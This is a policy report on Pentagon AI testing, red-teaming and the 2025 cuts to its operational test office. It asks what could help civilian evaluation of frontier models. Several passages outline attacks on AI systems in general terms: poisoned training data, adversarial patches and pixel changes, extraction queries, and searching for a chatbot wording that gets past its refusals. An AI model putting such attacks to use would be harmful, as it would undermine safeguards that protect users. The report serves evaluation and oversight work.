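# Pentagon AI Testing and Red-Teaming as a Resource for Civilian Oversight of Frontier AI

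## What Pentagon testing is and what scrutiny of frontier AI requires

Test and evaluation means measuring what a system does under set conditions and judging whether that is good enough for its purpose. For about four decades, the US Department of Defense has tested weapons independently of the people who build and buy them. In recent years it has also run programs to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to study how attackers can defeat them. Private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and the civilian side of the government has only a small office to examine them. The military's methods, staff, laboratories and legal powers might help that office, but how much depends on what military testers do and how closely a chatbot or a coding agent resembles the things they usually test.

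### Testing a drone's image classifier

A drone might carry a camera and software that labels each vehicle below it as a truck, tank or ambulance. The software is an image classifier, meaning it learned to assign labels from a large collection of example pictures.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to see whether a system meets its technical specification. Contractors and the government both do it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For the classifier, testers would run pictures whose contents they already know and count the mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show a tank, and the classifier reports a tank in 110 pictures and is right about 88. Its recall, the share of the tanks it found, is 88 percent. Its precision, the share of its tank reports that are correct,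 is 80 percent. Its overall accuracy is 96.6 percent, but a classifier that never reported a tank would score 90 percent. If the specification calls for 90 percent recall, the system fails by two tanks.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Soldiers from an ordinary unit would fly the drone at dusk and in dust, over vehicles under camouflage nets. Testers would record whether the unit found the tanks in time to act, and whether the operators noticed when a label was wrong. A classifier that met its specification can still fail this test. If most of its alarms turn out to be farm tractors, for example, the operators will stop checking the alarms. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which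 governs operational testing of AI, testers also hold back an independent set of test data that the developer never sees and that includes unfamiliar examples.

A red team tries to make the system fail or do harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. It could lay a printed patch on a tank's roof, slip false labels into the training pictures, or slightly change the pixels in an image. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the pixel attack on classifiers as an example. The team first needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker with a copy of the classifier, for example, can design a far better patch than one who has only seen the drone overhead. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often it would matter in the field, and repeated failed attacks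 may only mean that the team was not very good.

Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Pentagon's AI office, also warn about specialists who work separately. Security testers may check the software for known vulnerabilities without trying a doctored image, while a safety board approves the mechanical parts, so the system passes both reviews even though a doctored image could still fool it.

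Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. It requires an argument as well as tests. The argument starts with a written claim, such as that a classifier will find nine in ten tanks when the drone flies by day, over desert, below a stated height. Test results, field trials and red-team reports then serve as evidence for the claim. Kapusta and colleagues call the whole an assurance case, and they limit the confidence to a system "operating within its defined scope", so the argument in this example would not cover flights over snow. Their framework also calls for reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes, such as retraining. It has no passing grade; the developers set the criteria, and the people with a stake in the system decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

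### Who does what

Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Formally changing the department's name would require an act of Congress.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational testing and live-fire testing, which measures how well systems survive attack and how lethal they are. The director is a civilian appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. By law, the director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the director can give views directly to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval. The same law limits the director to an advisory role in developmental testing.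 In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered staff cuts at the office.

The office approves plans and reviews results. The military services run the tests through agencies such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research, including how to attack AI systems and measure their resistance to attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has a newer role under Executive Order 14409. Its director determines which commercial models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold.

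The remaining office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), has changed its name and its place in the department more than the others. It began work on February 1, 2022, under the Department of Defense memorandum *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), and reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's earlier AI office. It issues guidance and methods for testing AI and develops common tools with the test offices.

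On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion", and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the force would take it to mean that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy, disagreed, saying in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had freed his staff to deliver tools faster. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) traces the change to a September order in which President Trump required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The renaming marked no technical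 milestone, and the department said that existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The office's rank probably matters less for testing than what else its under secretary oversees. The same official sets policy for developmental testing and now also leads the office charged with getting AI into use quickly. Before the renaming, the CDAO website described the mission as "accelerating" adoption and listed nine leaders, none with a title in testing or assurance. Vincent found that by late November the site named only two leaders. This is weak evidence that testing work has shrunk, since people can do it without being listed, but it does mean that outsiders cannot easily find out who is responsible for it.

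### How a frontier model differs from a weapon

The drone's classifier and frontier models are both unpredictable, so unpredictability is not the main difference between them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter the output, the inner workings are opaque, and behavior depends in complex ways on the training data. All of this applies to frontier models, which also present several further difficulties.

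A frontier model has no single mission, unlike the classifier, whose test results all relate to finding vehicles. The same general-purpose model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, and its users keep finding uses that its makers did not plan. Operational testers would not know which users to recruit or which conditions to call realistic. Assurance has the same problem because it needs a defined scope. A program office could build a sound argument for a model that summarizes maintenance records on a closed network, but nobody could do so for the model without specifying a use.

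Frontier models also have no fixed specification. A weapon's buyer states what it must do, so a test can end in a pass or a fail. Officials who worry about frontier models mostly want to know whether a model has abilities that no customer ordered, such as helping someone break into a power company's network. Someone has to decide which abilities to look for and how much of each is too much before a test result can mean anything.

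The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It leaves both out until procedures mature. The guidebook, published two months later, defers the testing of generative AI to future editions. Anything defense testers know about frontier models therefore came from sources other than these two documents.

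Frontier AI models also change quickly. GAO found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and Pentagon test planning developed around schedules like that. An AI company can retrain a model or attach new tools to it within weeks, and it can change the hidden instructions that steer the model in an afternoon. Each change may make earlier test results out of date. The Department of Defense guidebook says that even for military systems, rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalize from any particular test. A Pentagon program manager can write into the contract which changes require a retest, but an outside evaluator may not learn that a model has changed.

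Military testers get access to a system's internals because the government is paying for the system. Under the manual, they work with program managers on contracts that can secure access to the training data, the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the developer's computing environment. Even then, according to the guidebook, traditional data rights might not give the government key information about a machine-learning model. A civilian overseer that isn't buying the system has no contract through which to secure such access.

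The last difference, which has no close parallel in weapons testing, is that some of a model's abilities appear only when testers draw them out, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it but succeed when the tester supplies a worked example, lets it run programs, or gives it more attempts. Suppose a model can write a working break-in program in 2 percent of its attempts. A tester who tries once will almost always conclude that it cannot. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, and an attacker who can check which program works needs only one. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester with only the public version may measure the model's refusals and learn little about its abilities. A poor score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and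 the gap between the score and the model's true ability depends on the tester's skill, time and access.

### The civilian body that would receive the help

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its newest name, but most documents about it use the older abbreviation. The center leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. Companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI submit models under voluntary agreements. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research,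 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. Borrowed staff and equipment could make up for the center's small size but would do less about its other problems.

### Five questions for each case

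The answers to five questions determine whether a piece of Pentagon testing could help CAISI or another civilian overseer, and a program can do well on one question and badly on another.

1. Does the method carry over? A procedure that relies on a specification or a combat mission will need rebuilding. One that measures how a model holds up against a skilled attacker may need much less work.

2. Do the people have the right skills? An engineer who can instrument a missile shot may never have tried to elicit anything from a language model. On the other hand, a military hacker or a chemical-weapons specialist can recognize a dangerous answer that most AI engineers would miss.

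3. Are the facilities usable? Open desert is of little use for testing software that produces text. A replica of an industrial control network, which a model could attack without harming anyone, would be worth borrowing, and so would secure computers on which a company would agree to place its model. Security rules may then keep out the civilians who need to use them.

4. Is there legal authority over a commercial product? The Pentagon's access normally comes with a purchase. If the department does not buy a model, its test manuals give it no claim on the company, and CAISI's agreements last only as long as the companies agree to them.

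5. Are the testers independent, and are their findings public? Independence has to hold against the company selling the model and also against officials who are eager to use it. The operational test director has legal protection from the department's buyers, while the CDAO is itself in the business of adoption. Publication is a separate matter, since an honest classified finding may guide a decision but leaves outsiders unable to check it. Even the rules can stay out of sight: the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

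## The operational test office: independent testing and the 2025 staff cuts

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 because it no longer trusted the military services to report honestly on their own weapons. The services ran the tests and wrote up the results for weapons they had spent years developing and wanted to buy. Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes concern at the time that the services were hiding the truth about new weapons and compromising tests. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun as two of the scandals behind the law. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office. Congress added live-fire testing to its duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored troop carrier,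 according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### How the law protects the director

The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose a director for fitness alone, without regard to party. The president can remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director can read any Department of Defense record he or she considers necessary and send observers to any operational test in the department. The director must also give congressional committees the information they request about operational testing.

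Congress tied the office's work to production so that the services could not ignore it. The military usually builds a small first batch of a major weapon, known as low-rate initial production, before committing to full-rate production. Under the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program cannot start until the director approves the plan, including its funding, in writing. The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond the first batch until Congress has received the director's report on the results.

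The director has no veto, so the department can still buy a weapon that the director has found ineffective in combat. Officials told CNN in 2025 that the office cannot legally shut anything down. The law's main effect is that Congress learns of negative findings before the department spends most of the money. The department can also send a weapon to troops before the production decision, in which case the director reports as soon as practicable afterward.

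### One test, from plan to report

Suppose the drone with the image classifier is expensive enough to count as a major program. Testing begins with a written plan, long before anyone flies the drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the general procedure for operational and live-fire tests, and the department's December 2024 manual adds requirements for AI. The drone's master test plan has to describe the model's known limits, how the developer collected its pictures, which measures the testers will use, and how they will build a set of test pictures that the developer never sees. An assessment of what could go wrong on a mission, and how badly, determines how much testing the drone needs.

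An Army test agency then writes the detailed plan. The plan might call for an ordinary infantry company to make 40 flights in two weeks, some at dusk, over real tanks, decoys and farm tractors. The director decides how many drones the Army must buy for the test and judges whether the plan could answer the question. If the plan scheduled all 40 flights at noon over bare sand, the director could withhold approval, and the test could not go ahead. The drone program pays for the test from its own budget.

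After a readiness review, the soldiers fly the drone. The manufacturer's employees cannot take part in the test unless the Army also plans to have them operate or maintain the drone in combat. Otherwise a company engineer could adjust the camera between flights, and the results would partly reflect the engineer's work.

Suppose the unit finds 34 of 40 real tanks but takes so long to confirm each one that 12 of the 34 drive away before anyone can act. The classifier's recall is 85 percent, but the unit got useful warning of only 22 tanks, or 55 percent. An operational test is meant to measure the second number. Simulations can cover conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but the law does not accept a simulation or a study of design documents alone as an operational test.

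The Army agency analyzes its data, and the director analyzes the results separately. The director then reports whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the drone is effective and suitable for combat. An adequate test may show that the drone is bad, but even a high score on an inadequate test leaves its quality unknown. The defense secretary can attach comments, but no one can soften the report before it reaches Congress, which must receive exactly the same version the secretary did.

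### What the office added for AI

The Department of Defense manual discusses at length how a machine-learning system differs from an ordinary machine. Training a model twice on the same pictures can produce two different models, so the test plan must state when and how often the developer retrains. The pictures withheld for testing must not include any that the developer used for training, tuning or its own tests, and the collection must grow over time. Testers also record whether soldiers can predict what the system will do.

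Deliberate attacks on the model come under live-fire testing. The manual requires testers to include false training data, inputs designed to fool the model, and questions designed to extract information from it. Attacks on chatbots fall into much the same categories.

The manual also requires the test organizations to support monitoring after the drone enters service, including a way to return to an earlier version of the model if the new one causes problems. They must be able to detect when incoming pictures no longer resemble the ones the developer used for training.

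In its fiscal 2024 annual report, the operational test office (DOT&E) presented the December 2024 policies as a response to rapid technological change. The office also sponsored outside research on the subject. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists as sponsors the office's chief scientist, its software and AI advisor, and the acting head of its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate disappeared in the 2025 reorganization.

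### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the classifier gets through 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would pass each trial with probability 0.99 and all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Because a clean run would be that unlikely, a statistician would say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, if n trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate p consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

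Weapons testers rarely get 300 trials. Twelve missile shots without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent. A text model is much cheaper to run, so a civilian tester might run 3,000 trials and, if none failed, rule out rates above 0.1 percent. But popular models also get far more use than missiles. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a service that answers a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times daily.

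The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, reflect the same mix of conditions as real use, and all involve the same system. Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. If the 300 pictures come from ten flights, and the classifier always gets either every picture from a flight right or every one wrong, the test amounts to only ten trials, and the bound is about 26 percent.

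An enemy breaks the assumption about conditions, because the failure rate is an average over the inputs that testers drew, and an enemy does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a certain paint pattern always makes the classifier miss a tank, and something like it appears in one ordinary scene in 10,000. A test on 300 random scenes would miss the pattern about 97 percent of the time. The bound could still be correct, since the classifier might fail in far fewer than 1 percent of ordinary scenes. But an enemy who knew the pattern could paint it on every tank, and the classifier would miss them all.

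Running more random trials is a poor remedy, because it would take about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the pattern once. The same problem arises with a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in 300 randomly chosen wordings but complies with the one an attacker spent a week looking for. Testers have to search for such weaknesses too, but 300 failed attempts by a red team don't give the statistical bound that 300 random trials would, because each attempt builds on the ones before it.

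An update breaks the last assumption, because the 300 trials tested the old model. Without more evidence, the new model's failure rate could be anything. A tester can recover part of the result by running both versions on the same fresh pictures, which is close to what the manual calls differential testing. The new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two disagree. If they give the same label on 300 random pictures, they probably disagree on less than 1 percent of ordinary pictures, so the new failure rate is probably below about 2 percent. Confidence in that figure is lower, at least 90 percent, because it combines two bounds and either might be wrong.

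This comparison takes little work for a classifier, because nobody has to check what the pictures show. It works less well for a chatbot, because two versions seldom produce identical text. Someone has to judge each pair of answers, so the tester might as well repeat the whole test on the new version. With updates every few weeks, a civilian tester would need to automate most of that judging.

### The May 2025 order

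On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. According to the memo, these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth put all of the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties.

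The memo also ended contractor support within seven days. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that some people see as a possible assessor of commercial models. The institute managed the department's raw test data, and GAO found that halting its work disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. During that time, according to the Warren letter, the remaining staff were trying to cover for colleagues who had left.

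GAO's June 2026 review gives the office's authorized civilian positions at three dates:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
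| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of these positions in a month and had regained about a quarter of the losses by January. The cyber program was nearly back to its old size, but the land warfare unit had recovered only one of the 15 positions it lost.

Other published totals differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff before the order at 94, with 82 civilians and 12 military members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and the Warren letter also uses 126. The table has no row for the emerging-technologies directorate, which may account for some of the difference.

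The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer needed. According to an October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, Quade told the senator on August 5 that the list had 251 programs, but two days later the test office's website showed a list dated July 31 with 94 fewer.

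The office's coverage is thinnest for programs on a fast track, the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the services skip many of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The law does not explicitly give the office oversight of fast-track programs, and some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Many AI projects aim for quick delivery, so this gap could matter more for them than for ships or aircraft.

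### Were the cuts justified?

The department justifies the cuts on grounds of duplication and speed. The services already have test agencies, and a Pentagon statement to CNN attributed the cuts to "rooting out redundancies". In November 2025, Hegseth said that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", on the theory that troops are worse off waiting years for a weapon than receiving an imperfect one soon. The complaint about slowness has some merit. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's test policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices, such as bringing testers in early and testing repeatedly as a design changes. In its summary of the reorganization, GAO also acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes.

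However, testing earlier and more often takes more testers' time, and the order left fewer testers. The duplication argument also omits the reason for the second layer. The services' test agencies belong to the same organizations that want the weapons, and Congress set up a separate office because it had seen the problems this caused. An independent check requires some overlap, but that alone does not show how many people it needs. The increase from 30 positions to 45 suggests that the department found 30 too few.

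The motive for the order is also disputed. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, had at least partly triggered the order. The Pentagon denied any connection. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the sources are anonymous and the internal review is not public. The department could have helped its case by releasing the analysis behind the $300 million estimate, but according to the Warren letter, it had given Congress no justification for the reorganization as of May 2026. It had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the changes affected testing.

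GAO's evidence of harm comes mainly from the office's action officers, the employees who assess individual programs. They said they now had more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, and they identified electronic warfare as a particular gap. Their account fits the staffing figures, and GAO agreed that the office had lost capacity, but action officers have an interest in a larger office. Nobody has confirmed that troops received a weapon with a flaw the old office would have caught. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office that examines fewer weapons will also document fewer flaws. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the cost of faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings, which is plausible given the price of a major weapon.

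The office also lost its deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. It replaced them with lower-ranking employees who also kept their existing jobs. The Warren letter quotes GAO's finding that the senior posts had shaped how relevant the military services considered the office. Rank probably helps a tester who has to tell a general that his program is failing, even when the law already guarantees access to the data.

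On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Defense News reported that readers now needed a Defense Department access card, and that an official had said the change was meant to keep foreign adversaries from using AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, since harmless facts can reveal sensitive information when combined. But the law requires an annual report to Congress in a form that needs no safeguarding, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. POGO found that anyone who knew the old web addresses could still open the files on August 17, and it made its own archive.

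### What a civilian tester could copy

Several parts of the test office's law could help fix weaknesses at CAISI, which depends on companies' consent and whose independence is in doubt. Congress could give a civilian director access to defined records and the ability to report directly to lawmakers, and require the president to explain any removal. It could bar an AI company's employees from helping to test that company's model. It could also copy the law's funding rule, so that the developer pays for the test but has no say in who conducts it.

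The practice of testing with ordinary users would be just as useful to borrow. In an operational test of a chatbot that gives medical advice, testers would recruit patients and nurses, let them use it as they normally would, and record what they did next. To test a model's hacking ability, they might recruit beginners and professionals and see how much the model helps each group. The law does not accept simulation or paperwork as a complete test. A fairly direct equivalent for AI would be to count a benchmark score or the developer's own safety report as evidence, but not as a substitute for a test with people. Someone would still have to choose which uses to test.

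Mandatory reporting is harder to apply to frontier AI because it depends on a decision that must wait for the report. For weapons, that decision is the move to full-rate production. The obvious substitute for AI is a model's public release, and a limited release to selected customers could correspond to the small first batch of weapons. But the Pentagon can delay production because it is the buyer, whereas a civilian agency would need a new law to delay a company's release. A weaker version would not delay release but would require the tester to send the same report to Congress and the public at the same time. That would still be better than keeping the findings private, and it would suit models that companies update too often for a long review each time.

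The 2025 cuts also revealed a weakness in the statute. It entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff" but did not define "sufficient", and the secretary still eliminated two-thirds of the civilian positions in the GAO table. In December 2025, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and authorized the director to hire federally funded research centers for help. The same act gave the director a new duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. This duty could mean no more than good coordination, but the department's buyers could also use it to argue against an inconvenient test. A law creating a civilian tester would protect it better by setting a minimum budget or staff and requiring the agency to keep test data on its own systems.

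How well legal protection works also depends on who directs the office. According to Stimson's history of the office, which cites a 1988 GAO review, some past directors authorized compromised tests and inaccurate reports. Publishing the test plan and the underlying data, where secrecy allows, would let outsiders notice when a director is too accommodating.

### Whether the office has anything left to lend

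The operational test office has very few people to spare. In January 2026 it had 45 civilian positions, including those in the front office, and its most recent list had 173 programs. That is nearly four programs per position, up from about three before the 2025 staff cuts. The office was still analyzing its workload in June 2026. Its AI duties are also likely to grow because the department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for faster adoption.

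Even if the staff had time, their skills would be an imperfect match. The office's AI manual does not cover generative models, and the directorate that sponsored research on testing AI no longer exists. The office's cyber assessment program is the most promising exception. It has regained most of its positions, and its staff, who test how well military networks withstand intruders, could help CAISI design realistic tests of a model's hacking ability. But the program has nine positions in total, so it could more easily review a test plan than run a test.

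The director's legal powers cannot be lent to a civilian tester. The right to see records covers only Department of Defense records, and the power to approve test plans covers only the department's own programs, so neither applies to a model the military has not bought. The office can more easily share its experience in writing and reviewing test plans. A few of the employees who left in 2025, after years of reporting unwelcome findings to the military services, might help a civilian tester more than current staff on loan would.

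## Task Force Lima, 2023–2024: deciding where generative AI could be used

The CDAO had been studying generative AI for 16 months when the Pentagon's test policy of December 2024 left it out. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the office on August 10, 2023. In her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she directed the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. The main subject was large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The first of the memo's five objectives was to accelerate promising projects.

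Craig Martell, who had come from the ride-hailing company Lyft to run the CDAO, led the effort. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo managed it day to day with a core team of about 15 people and about 500 contacts elsewhere, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. The task force could recommend guidance to the CDAO's leaders but not issue it. Lugo later said that the task force gave military units information and left the decisions to them.

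### From 180 requests to 15 areas

The task force began by asking the department how its people were using, or wanted to use, generative AI. By November 2023 it had collected about 180 use cases. Hicks said they included debugging software and speeding up assessments of battle damage. A few were already in operation, such as a tool that answered questions about personnel policy. By March 2024 the task force had nearly 230 use cases, according to MeriTalk, and its staff were sorting them by the capability each one needed.

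Many requests were too vague to evaluate. In Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024), Lugo estimated that about 60 percent were only for a chatbot. Without a stated task, nobody can work out how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The task force eventually grouped hundreds of workflows into 15 areas. Eight were warfighting functions, including intelligence, logistics, operational planning and cyber operations. The other seven, including health care information, legal analysis and procurement, came under enterprise management, the department's term for running itself as an organization. These areas are useful for planning budgets but too broad for judging risk. Logistics, for example, covers both drafting a packing list and estimating how much fuel a convoy needs to return.

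As part of this work, staff from several combatant commands, which direct military operations, tried an AI tool in a single-blind test in March 2024, during one of the CDAO's regular experiments. They had to recommend quickly how to move supplies. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who directed the experiments, told a conference that language models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but MeriTalk's account of his remarks includes no error rates.

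### Judging the task before the model

In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, William Streilein (2024), the CDAO's chief technology officer, described the method in three steps. The evaluator lists the capabilities that a use requires, decides how heavily the use depends on each one, and only then asks whether a particular model is good enough. Lugo compared the model to a self-driving car and the use to the road. A car that can handle an empty highway may be unsafe in a crowded town, so a model's rating means little without a specified use.

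Suppose the Army wants one model to summarize both meeting notes and intelligence reports, and the model drops 2 percent of important points at random. Both jobs require picking out the important points and restating them accurately. If a meeting produced ten decisions, the chance that the summary omits at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Someone who attended the meeting would probably notice the omission.

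An overnight batch of 500 intelligence reports might also contain ten important points, so the chance of an omission is again 18 percent. But the officer reading the summary has not seen the reports, and the missing point could be the only sign of an attack. An analyst would have to read all 500 reports to find it, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The same model could therefore be acceptable for summarizing meetings but not intelligence reports. It might still help the analyst decide which reports to read first, as long as somebody reads the rest.

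Martell applied much the same test in public. In Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023), he accepted first drafts that a responsible person would edit, but ruled out "anything kinetic", meaning uses involving lethal weapons. His main concern was hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false text. He told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that checking the output was extremely difficult and that letting novices replace experts was dangerous, according to Breaking Defense's *'Useful' or 'dangerous'* (2024). Representative Matt Gaetz replied that he had seen many novices perform like experts with these tools. Martell answered that he was "totally on board" wherever the output was easy to check.

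### What checking costs

Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute quantified this problem in a presentation included in Streilein's slides. Let H be the time a person takes to do a task alone, M the time the model takes to draft it, and V the time the person takes to check the draft. If the person accepts each draft with probability p and otherwise asks for another, the average number of drafts is 1/p and the average total time is (M + V)/p. The model saves time only if p exceeds (M + V)/H. The last column below applies that formula to Johnson's times.

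| Task | Person alone | Model's draft | Checking | Acceptance rate needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing a short command script | 5 min | 3 s | 30 s | 11% |
| Summarizing ten pages | 45 min | 20 s | 30 min | 67% |
| Extracting names and other details from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | Cannot break even |

A user can easily check a script by running it. Checking a summary takes much longer because the user has to compare it with the original, and more than half of all requests for new drafts could still leave the user worse off. Johnson warned that the data were minimal and came from fairly skilled people, and that repeated attempts are not truly independent.

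Johnson also expected less skilled people to gain more, since they take longer to do the task unaided. Martell thought they were most at risk. Both could be right, because the formula measures only time and assumes the user rejects bad drafts. A novice who cannot recognize a bad summary will accept it quickly, and the formula will count the mistake as a productivity gain.

Automated checking would help, but the CDAO's early results were discouraging. One experiment used SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same question several times and treats inconsistent answers as likely hallucinations. According to the slides, one version of the score had little relationship with experts' ratings of accuracy and another had none. A model can repeat the same false answer every time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. Other researchers had found the method more promising, and its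 value may depend on the use, a possibility noted in the slides. Comparing the scores with expert judgment for some 230 uses would have been a lot of work for a core team of 15.

### The guidance and the missing scale

The task force's first product was interim guidance in late 2023. The CDAO kept the text internal, but DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI* reports a spokesperson's description of it. The guidance asked each part of the department to document the risks of each use, justify the risks it accepted and plan how to reduce the others, but did not ban the tools. It required users to keep classified and other restricted information out of public chatbots and advised them to verify all outputs. The military services could be stricter, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT.

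CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a more detailed public toolkit, with questions and assessments for each stage of a project and 33 tools added specifically for generative AI. It starts with a screening guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the job. A civilian agency could adopt the toolkit with little change. Its weakness as a means of oversight is that project leaders use it to assess their own projects.

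The CDAO had also promised a maturity model, a scale for matching language models to uses. Streilein said in March 2024 that the first version would appear at the end of June. It would include test datasets, a procedure for fitting a model into a workflow, and five levels describing how far a model could be trusted to handle accuracy and completeness by itself. Martell told Congress that companies had claimed level five when the technology was at level three, with a few examples at level four.

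*LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DOD* (Gray, 2024), a contractor's proposal, would rate each of a model's characteristics, such as truthfulness and robustness, as basic, developing or mature. Each job would have its own minimum for each characteristic. This fits a method that judges each use separately better than a single rating for the whole model would. Only a mature rating, near or above the best human performance, would permit work without supervision.

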